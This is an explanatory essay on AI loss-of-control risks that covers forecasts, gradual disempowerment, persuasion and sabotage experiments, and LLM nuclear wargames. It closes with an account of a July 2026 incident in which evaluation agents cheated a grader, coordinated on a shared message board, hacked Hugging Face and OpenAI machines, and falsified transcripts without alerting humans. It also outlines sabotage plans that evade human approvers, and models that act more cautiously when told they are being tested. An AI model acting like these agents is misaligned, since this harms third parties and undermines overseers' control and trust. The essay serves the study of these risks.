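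When *AI 2027* was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later. They then moved their forecasts later. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April their forecasts were moving earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

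In their latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The biggest influence on them was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

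Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such an acceleration by November at under 4%. A model that missed by so much could miss again in either direction. The forecasts also concern AI's capabilities and provide little evidence about whether a president would turn down a pause or commanders would give up control. The forecasters want people to decide differently. In July they proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and in November they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

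### States that no longer need their people

Kulveit and colleagues think governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but that it may matter more that rulers have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and run offices. A state that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted motivated soldiers had reason to extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will turn up and obey. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a state without it.

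A hypothetical example shows how people lose leverage over their government when AI does the work. Suppose taxes on people's labour provide 80% of a government's revenue, and a general strike stops half of that labour. The government loses 40% of its income and has to negotiate. Now suppose AI companies provide most of the revenue and taxes on human labour only 10%. The same strike costs the government 5% of its income, so it can wait, even though the strikers may be as numerous and angry as before and may still have the right to vote.

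Soldiers and officials are a second safeguard because they can refuse orders. Replacing them with AI removes that safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues list three reasons why governments would do it anyway: governments fear falling behind other states, AI administration is fast and cheap, and AI that works as intended does not take bribes or build its own power base.

People could lose control this way even if no AI system had a hidden goal. In the ministry from the earlier example, the assistant might choose the minister's reports fairly. Another system processes benefit claims, a third drafts regulations, and the ministry stops hiring people to learn these jobs. Every system does what its operator asked. Ten years later, few people inside the ministry could run it without these systems, and the ministry needs little from people outside it.

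Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of human influence in one area to cause losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which makes protective laws harder to pass. People could end up living well under efficient governments they can no longer influence or, in the extreme case, lose even the means to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues admit nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent this, and they think aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

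The best historical evidence for gradual disempowerment comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue. These governments tax their citizens less and are often less accountable to them. Norway, though, has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, with courts and parties that were well established before the oil arrived. Pensioners also have considerable political influence without doing paid work. Both cases suggest that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. But the governments in both cases still rely on human officials, judges and soldiers, so neither case shows what would happen if governments no longer needed people in those roles.

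### Control as a loop

Both accounts need a clear definition of the control that people lose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whoever has control repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes and checks whether the intervention worked.

People can use AI in any part of this loop. The minister's assistant helps with sensing when it selects reports, with deciding when it recommends a policy, and with intervening when it sends instructions to another department. An assistant involved in all three stages could cause a problem, report that all is well and recommend more of the same. A ministry that leaves one stage to people, for example by sending inspectors to check whether a programme works, has some chance of noticing the problem.

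Besides a working loop, control requires that people can change their goals, that the parts of the organisation work towards roughly the same ends, and that the organisation has enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Chin and colleagues call this capacity "requisite variety". AI can reduce it by letting staff lose their skills, or overwhelm it, as when fake evidence floods the courts. The judges then lose some control, although no AI system has gained any.

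Chin and colleagues use "loss of control" more broadly than most writers on AI risk do. Their examples include an airline chatbot that promised discounts against company policy. This definition is too broad to identify a catastrophe, but it helps show where control failed. In the race ending, the committee first loses its ability to detect what is happening, while keeping its authority to decide. In gradual disempowerment, citizens may see clearly what is happening but have no way to intervene.

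The AI 2027 scenario and the theory of gradual disempowerment also raise the question of who is in control, and at what level. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, a committee has control and the public has very little. Saying that "humans" remained in charge would be true but would leave out most of what citizens care about.

### How the two accounts differ

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Gradual disempowerment |
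|---|---|---|
| Motive | A misaligned system and its successors seek power | Companies and states seek profit, security and efficiency |
| Speed | About two months from the committee's vote to the likely loss of control, and under three years to the takeover | No timetable, and no sudden jump in ability needed |
| Visibility | People see the deployments but not the system's aims | People see the changes, but prosperity may hide their loss of influence |
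| Point of no return | Probably the end of December 2027 | No single date; it comes when people lack the means to reverse the change |

In its race ending, AI 2027 places the point of no return in December 2027 because officials will soon trust Agent-5 too much to try to shut it down. There is no robot army at that point, and Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still "pull the plug". People lose the will to stop the system before they lose the physical means, so a well-guarded off switch would help only if someone independent of the system could decide to use it.

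An off switch is much less useful against gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single agent or event to blame. A ministry could replace every model it uses with a competitor's and still depend on AI just as much. It is more useful to keep enough trained people to do essential work and to practise working without AI. A week-long drill could show whether a ministry can manage without its AI systems, which an audit of the models would not reveal.

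The two processes could also reinforce each other. A misaligned system could more easily take control of a government that had already dismissed the staff who could replace that system. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, where alignment succeeds, moves towards the world that Kulveit and colleagues describe. By 2029 in that ending, people can see that almost all government revenue will soon come from AI companies, and *AI 2027* compares this to a poor country with giant oil fields.

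### Slow institutions

Both accounts assume that governments will let AI do a great deal. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organisations to take decades to change how they work, even after AI methods have been invented and built into products. Factories gained little from electricity until owners had redesigned buildings and jobs around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

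Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that alignment is not the only way to keep control of AI. Organisations can audit a system, restrict its access, monitor it and build in ways to shut it off, much as they do with other risky technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend a growing share of their work supervising AI. In their view, a better model does not automatically gain power, because people decide what to connect it to.

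The rapid AI progress of 2026 does not refute those who expect slower change, because their argument is mainly about how quickly institutions adopt AI. That argument does cast doubt on the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which a government goes from limited use of AI to deep dependence on it within months. The scenario itself includes bureaucratic delay, with procurement rules holding back the Department of Defense in late 2026. It overcomes that delay through an arms race, a leading company that has the President's support, and zones where the government suspends normal rules. These are possible, but each needs political approval, and courts or legislators could block it.

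Narayanan and Kapoor expressly leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves secret capabilities and unusual dynamics, so their case is weakest where commanders feel the most pressure to automate. Slow adoption may also only delay gradual disempowerment. A state could still stop needing its citizens, even if the change took forty years. People would have many elections in that time in which to change course, but this would help only if they noticed the problem while they still had bargaining power.

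### Does competition leave people a choice?

Kulveit and colleagues write that decision-makers who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually lose out to those who do not. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this claim treats technology as a force that sweeps people along. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who argued that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička criticizes gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse, when real societies also push back. He expects AI to provoke movements, countermovements and perhaps serious conflict.

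The criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but mostly to explain why it would fail once states have AI-run surveillance and no need for workers. They give little reason to think it would fail now, when states need workers and soldiers. Public anger does not guarantee success, however. *AI 2027* includes protests, subpoenas and an extremely unpopular OpenBrain, yet in the race ending a ten-person committee still decides the outcome.

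Whether competition forces a state to delegate military command to AI depends on what its leaders believe. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning a confrontation if people approve each military order, and a 70% chance if an AI system commands its forces. If losing control of the forces would be as bad as defeat, delegating is the better choice as long as the risk of losing control is below about 29%. If leaders think losing control would be four times as far below victory as defeat is, the limit drops to about 5%. Rivalry alone therefore does not force a state to delegate, and a cautious government could reasonably refuse. But in the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 supplies the evidence leaders would use to estimate that risk, and it can make a 30% risk look like 1%.

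A government's beliefs about its rival also matter. Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. The same can happen in an arms race. If each government expects the other to hand command to AI, each has a reason to go first, and both expectations come true. This supports Jedlička's view that interpretation shapes the outcome. It also gives governments a reason to use inspections and verified agreements, which can show each that its rival has held back.

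### Does gradual disempowerment need misalignment after all?

A sceptic might accept the theory's claims about taxes and soldiers but doubt that people would let themselves be disempowered. If AI systems served their users, they would honestly warn a voter who asked whether a new law would weaken voters, and help a minister design safeguards to keep the ministry accountable. On this argument, humanity could gradually become helpless only if its very capable AI advisers failed to warn it or worked against it, which would be misalignment.

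According to the theory of gradual disempowerment, a warning from an honest AI assistant would not give people bargaining power. Suppose every citizen and the government have honest assistants that do what their users want. The citizens' assistants explain that automating the police will make protest useless, while the government's assistant explains how to automate them. The government can go ahead because it controls the police. Companies also face a coordination problem, since every company in a market may know that replacing its staff will weaken the public and still see no gain in being the only one to refuse.

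This reply is strongest when some people gain power at the expense of others. Citizens could lose their influence to rulers with perfectly aligned AI, and the result would resemble an ordinary dictatorship with fewer ways to end it. The reply is weaker for the extreme outcome, in which the rulers lose control too. Rulers whose systems obeyed them could order a halt and would have strong reasons to do so before they became irrelevant. For everyone to lose power, either competition must keep even the most powerful people from stopping, or the systems must at some point fail to do what those people want. Kulveit and colleagues rely mainly on competition, so this part of their theory depends on the claim that rivals cannot agree to stop.

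## Experiments with AI advisers and simulated wars

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials follow slanted advice without noticing the slant, and the advice pushes them towards confrontation. Researchers have tested parts of both ideas in two kinds of experiment. In one, volunteers discuss a decision with an AI adviser that is working against them. In the other, language models lead fictional countries or advise real ones in an invented crisis.

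### Advisers that argue for the wrong answer

*Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (Benton et al., 2024), a paper from Anthropic, describes an early test in which people made a business decision with help from a model instructed to steer them to the wrong choice. The researchers counted how many people chose wrongly and how many became suspicious, because a model that pushes harder may mislead more people but be detected sooner.

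An example with invented numbers shows why both counts matter. Suppose a blunt adviser changes 60% of decisions and arouses suspicion in 30% of all decisions, while a gentle one changes 20% and arouses suspicion in 2%. If a ministry withdraws an adviser at the first suspicion, the blunt one will have changed about two decisions on average (0.60 ÷ 0.30) and the gentle one about ten (0.20 ÷ 0.02). A test that counted only wrong choices would make the blunt adviser look more dangerous.

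A test of this kind measures a model's ability to sabotage a decision. It can't measure propensity, because the researchers supplied the motive.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how people respond when the same adviser misleads them repeatedly. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. Depending on the participant's group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation tested how much participants still relied on it.

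When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a previously helpful assistant 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat the two assistants as equally persuasive when there was no feedback. Reliance tended to be high from the start and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. In a separate experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

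The questions were deliberately hard, and a group of students who answered them without help got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. An official who knows a subject well may therefore be harder to mislead. But governments often get no feedback on the advice they follow, like participants in the condition without feedback. If a minister cancels a research programme on bad advice, nobody learns how the programme would have turned out. A ministry could create some feedback by asking its assistant questions that staff can already answer, although a model that detected these questions could answer them honestly and slant the rest.

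### A hidden goal without obvious manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a much larger test, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some discussed it with a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal and was told to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. Others used a version that had the same sort of covert goal but was told not to deceive them or invent facts. A third group read information cards that favoured one side. Participants could then act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment.

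In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8% otherwise. Yet it often changed people's views and behaviour about as much without those instructions as with them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Of the subjects tested, the model had its largest effect on investment decisions and its smallest on health. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in hypothetical scenarios, where giving an AI agent a hidden objective could worsen people's decisions, and adding sophisticated strategies made little further difference.

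A monitor that looks for threats and guilt-trips could approve a model whose advice is thoroughly slanted. Checking what the adviser recommends and who would benefit would be more useful than checking how manipulative it sounds.

Akbulut and colleagues use "propensity" to mean how often a model responds manipulatively when pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. Whether a model would acquire such a goal by itself is a separate question. The comparison group saw cards with a one-sided selection of arguments, so the study doesn't measure how far selection alone would move people who would otherwise have had an even-handed briefing. In the health study, the cards reinforced people's existing preferences more often than the model with only a covert goal did.

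### How persuasive the models have become

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that the amount of factual information in a model's replies did more to change political opinions than the model's size or its tailoring of arguments to the individual. In a later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and skilled human persuaders try to change people's views on British policy issues in text conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

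AI moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who chatted about something non-political. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and ordinary online workers by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the issues and researched them for about eight hours each. Extra coaching, with practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

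The AI's main advantage seems to have been the number of claims it made, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to messages of human length at human writing speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with whether people thought the persuader had lied (r = 0.05).

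Among people the researchers surveyed again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about elections months away, but less so about a minister who signs a contract the same afternoon they talk to an AI. A ministry's AI assistant would also talk to the minister every day, and the study covered only single conversations, so it didn't measure how the effects of repeated conversations add up.

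The participants were volunteers talking to strangers about issues they would not have to decide, and they lacked the competing sources of information a minister has. Knowing about the issue gave them only limited protection, since AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Competing sources would probably protect a minister more than expertise alone.

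### Hubinger's case for worrying about sabotage

A model would need to do much more than change one person's mind to sabotage a government. Evan Hubinger describes what else it would need in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, his personal follow-up to the Anthropic paper. He considers systems of roughly human ability, well beyond those tested in 2024 but short of superintelligence. He thinks most of the direct risk of an AI takeover comes from more capable systems, but that a takeover might be traced back to an earlier failure, in which people handed most alignment research to roughly human-level models and those models corrupted it.

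In one of his two scenarios, a model whose goal is to weaken the United States works as a virtual colleague across US federal agencies. Its developer does not monitor it there, for reasons of secrecy, but employees must approve every action. Some copies of the model induce employees to share classified information, and other copies pass it on through messages that look routine to whoever approves them. No human sees the whole plan, and the information eventually reaches China.

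According to Hubinger, the persuasion need not be very sophisticated. Employees who use a model all day might give it secrets by accident, and they could mistake a suspicious request for an ordinary error. It is harder for the model to understand where it is working, devise a good plan, follow that plan across many copies that may be unable to communicate with each other, and judge which actions would get it caught. The persuasion experiments measure almost none of these abilities.

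He therefore sketches a much harder test. A model would try to get a misaligned system past a simulated AI company's safety checks, by corrupting experiments or misleading the people who decide on its release. It would write one strategy in advance, and separate copies would have to carry it out without further contact unless they found a covert way to communicate. Teams of people would play the same game to calibrate the test. Most unprepared teams should fail, and some well-prepared ones should succeed. Hubinger does not expect anyone to build the full test soon. He would keep a model capable of such sabotage out of the company's everyday work until the developer can show that it is safe to use. One reader called this wildly unaffordable.

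Another reader replied that a sabotage attempt is more likely to fail and alert everyone than to succeed the first time. Hubinger partly agrees, because he expects people to recover from any single act of sabotage if they find evidence of it. The two therefore disagree largely about whether sabotage would be detected, and Anthropic itself rates detection as only a weak protection in government.

### Models in charge of a crisis

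A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides in a conflict. Researchers began using language models as players several years ago. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make decisions for simulated nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the results, reporting that all five showed significant escalation at the start. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. A 2025 study of 12 newer models found much the same.

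In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had national security experts and language models play the same two-move crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. For the rest, the models' aggressiveness depended on which model the researchers used and whether they asked it to simulate a discussion among the players or just to state what the team would do. The simulated discussions had little real interaction, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background on decisions. Models were more aggressive than experts in some set-ups, but the study does not show that they are more aggressive in general.

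In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer games, 21 in all with a total of 329 turns. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on those of the early Cold War. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

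In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and 76% of the games escalated to threats of a strategic nuclear attack. The models differed considerably.

| Share of each model's games that reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
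| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. To calm a crisis, models only reduced their violence. Nuclear threats seldom worked, and after one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

The models also deceived each other. At low levels of conflict Claude usually did what it had announced, but at nuclear levels it often went further than announced. A saboteur would need to deceive in a similar way, but Claude was deceiving an opponent on behalf of the country it led. The result is weak evidence about whether it would deceive that country's own government.

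### Deadlines, rules and accidents

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and never won. With one, it used them every time and won 75% of games. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had made the model reluctant to escalate unless it faced certain defeat, but he cannot confirm this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Even so, the results are a fairly clear warning to ministries that a model that is cautious in an exercise with no time limit may not be cautious in a crisis with a deadline.

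The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead ended the game. A model that held back while its rival escalated generally lost ground. In some prompts, the aggressor was told that the opportunity might not come again and that it had to press its advantage. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk.

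Payne answers the worry about such prompts by noting that every model played both leaders and kept a distinctive style. This is good evidence that the models differ from one another. It doesn't show how often they would have used nuclear weapons under other rules, because they all played under the same ones.

A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises Payne for including accidents in the rates published for each model. His simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one to imitate the confusion of war. These accidents happened 46 times, in 86% of the games. They had the largest effect on the figures for all-out nuclear war, which occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and accidents turned GPT-5.2's lesser nuclear choices into it twice, so GPT-5.2's 14% in the table includes no deliberate choice of all-out war. The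 accidents explain less of the tactical nuclear use. They changed only about 7% of the models' roughly 650 choices.

### The same question asked five times

A benchmark from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI had less alarming results. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied the country the model was advising and the framing of the question, and ran each version five times on every model, collecting about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of responses and threatening to use them in 8–22%, depending on the model.

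Part of the gap between 2% and Payne's 95% arises because Jensen and colleagues report the share of single answers that chose nuclear use, whereas Payne reports the share of games with at least one use. His games averaged about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it (1 − 0.98^31). The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the rules, the choice of models and the need, in Payne's games, to respond to an opponent that was also escalating.

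The models' inconsistency may matter more to a government than their average answer. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would see one confident recommendation and not know that a second attempt might give the opposite. Asking several times takes little effort and would expose this inconsistency, but not a stable bias. Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation and also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

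The advice also varied by country. Across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and some openly threaten early use. They had no human experts answer the questions, so we can't tell whether 10% is high.

### What critics say about the wargames

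In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), the nuclear policy specialists Panda and Reddie argue that people have misread these studies. They see wargames as a way to study human judgement under pressure, including how players reason and argue with one another. A game with no human players provides evidence about language models but little about how a crisis between human leaders would unfold.

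They also offer an explanation for the escalation. Classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve at length, but much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on published text would therefore have learned from far more threats than doubts.

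This criticism refutes the claim that Payne's games predict how human leaders would behave. It is a weaker objection to using the games to study AI advisers, since that requires evidence about models. If Panda and Reddie are right about the cause, escalatory advice would be an error that models learned from their training text, and models from rival companies could share it. A second opinion from another model would then add less than it appears to. The benchmark gives some reason to doubt that models share this error, because the eight it tested differed more on escalation than on any other nuclear topic.

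None of this escalation amounts to a bid for power. The models were instructed to lead or advise a country, and they chose among actions it could take toward its rival. No option would have given the model itself more authority. A misaligned adviser seeking lasting influence might well recommend restraint, because a nuclear war could destroy the data centres it runs on. Its bias would more likely appear in advice about who should control the forces afterwards.

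Researchers could test more directly whether a model tends to favor expanding its own role. They could give it the same crisis twice, once with a plan that leaves human commanders in charge and once with an equally effective plan that gives the model a larger role, and see whether its advice changes. In a similar comparison, So and Imas varied who would receive a bonus. A consistent preference for the plan that benefits the model would be evidence of propensity, and neither the wargames nor the persuasion studies provide such evidence.

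The researchers would also have to avoid making it obvious that they were running a test. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, given forecasts of success, public support, casualties and cost. The average was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, and every model reported less willingness. The chance of success had been the most important factor in the ratings for 17 of the models, but with the added sentence, civilian casualties became the most important for 12.

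Chupilkin does not conclude that the models were faking. The sentence mentions both human values and a test, and either could have made the models more cautious. In both cases, a defence ministry choosing an AI adviser may find that the caution it measured in an obvious safety test does not carry over to ordinary use.

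## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In the wargames and persuasion studies, researchers told the models what to aim for. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company with a platform for sharing AI models and data, without any such instruction. (An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools.) The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, for which OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards, so the incident is evidence about systems under evaluation and only indirect evidence about systems in ordinary use.

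Two long accounts of the break-in appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to go through about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

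### From a message board to an attack

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. Some tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw does not allow a break-in. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in early July and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in a shared software service, where other agents found them. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They spent much of their effort trying to find a way to cheat that would help them all. That effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

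Impossible tasks were a major reason agents came to the board. Unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was nearly fifty times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents on the board usually joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before it began, over 90% took part.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of one group of servers. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

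Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research computers. On 19 July, some of them took full control of one machine and moved on to others connected to it. In a separate run the same day, agents based on a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. They then obtained credentials for other internal systems and may have exposed part of OpenAI's research network to the internet. OpenAI found that these actions did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. The reuse of the keys shows that access can outlast the agents that first obtained it, so switching off a misbehaving agent may not be enough to secure the systems it broke into.

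### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the message board (four, according to Greenblatt 2026), the agents had worked out how to produce the test's correct answers without doing the tasks. But they mistakenly believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a check. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, hoping to find clues in its private data about how the supposed grader worked so that they could fool it.

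METR had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the grader, 89 in solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 in shared equipment or credentials. The main motive was understanding the grader for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI's report puts more weight on stealing solutions. The two motives overlap, and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, though only about 5% of the agents came from it. The rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent.

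OpenAI set impossible tasks and the agents misunderstood the grading, so error partly explains the attack. Error does not explain why the agents went ahead, because many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded the hacking was an intended part of the test. The attack was not misuse either, because nobody ordered it, although agents gave one another assignments and may have treated these as instructions.

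A few agents held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher to ask for access because it considered the plan manipulative. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

The agents put more effort into deceiving the grader than into hiding from people. At least 20% expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of actions, though these were all small and obvious trials. METR found little reasoning about hiding from people, but it could have missed subtler cases because it relied heavily on an AI model that might itself have been misleading.

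### Reward-seeking

A model is reward-seeking if it acts to get a high score from whatever grades it, regardless of what its users want. This tendency can develop in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helping, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that acts to help its users.

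In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about their graders. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

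| Share of runs in which the model broke its promise | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Believed the grader rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

A model that followed its developers would have broken the promise less often in the first row than in the second. Both versions did the opposite, and the late version did so much more strongly. Højmark and colleagues usually measure the difference in log-odds, since percentages close to 0 or 100 have little room to move:

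gap = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ is how often the model shows a behaviour when it believes that the grader favours the behaviour and the developers do not, and p₂ is how often it does so when it believes the reverse. For the broken promises, the gap rises from about 0.7 in the early version to 4.2 in the late version, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's by about 68. Højmark and colleagues also found that the model's preference for the grader grew, on average, across 14 coding tests where the choice was trivial, such as which quotation marks to use.

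This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to follow its grader, but it does not show how the version of o3 that OpenAI released behaved. The effect also may not occur in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a blog post, repeated the method on Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and found no such effect. That was a course project on one model, so it is better read as a limit on the finding than as a refutation.

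Judging by OpenAI's training records, the model behind most of the attack may have formed the habit in training. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools could not do this. It took control of the computer it was working on, used that control to set the post's time and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model, as did sharing unauthorised information with other agents.

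Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits spread during such training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts. If all of them are at one game, a trick specific to that game can earn a reward 10,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 games, each such trick can earn a reward only ten times, but working out what the grader rewards can still earn one 10,000 times. *Physics of RL* had reached a similar hypothesis with a simpler model. Developers vary training to make models more useful, but if the prediction is right, this also favours reward-seeking.

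Reward-seeking does not explain everything the agents did in July. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as choosing whatever raises its score in the current training episode. But some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to gather information for the others. Many thought they had little left to lose, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others described helping their peers as altruistic. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and thinks they carried that habit over to improvised channels. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* also warns against assuming o3 was only a short-term reward-seeker, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

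### Could the same thing happen in a ministry?

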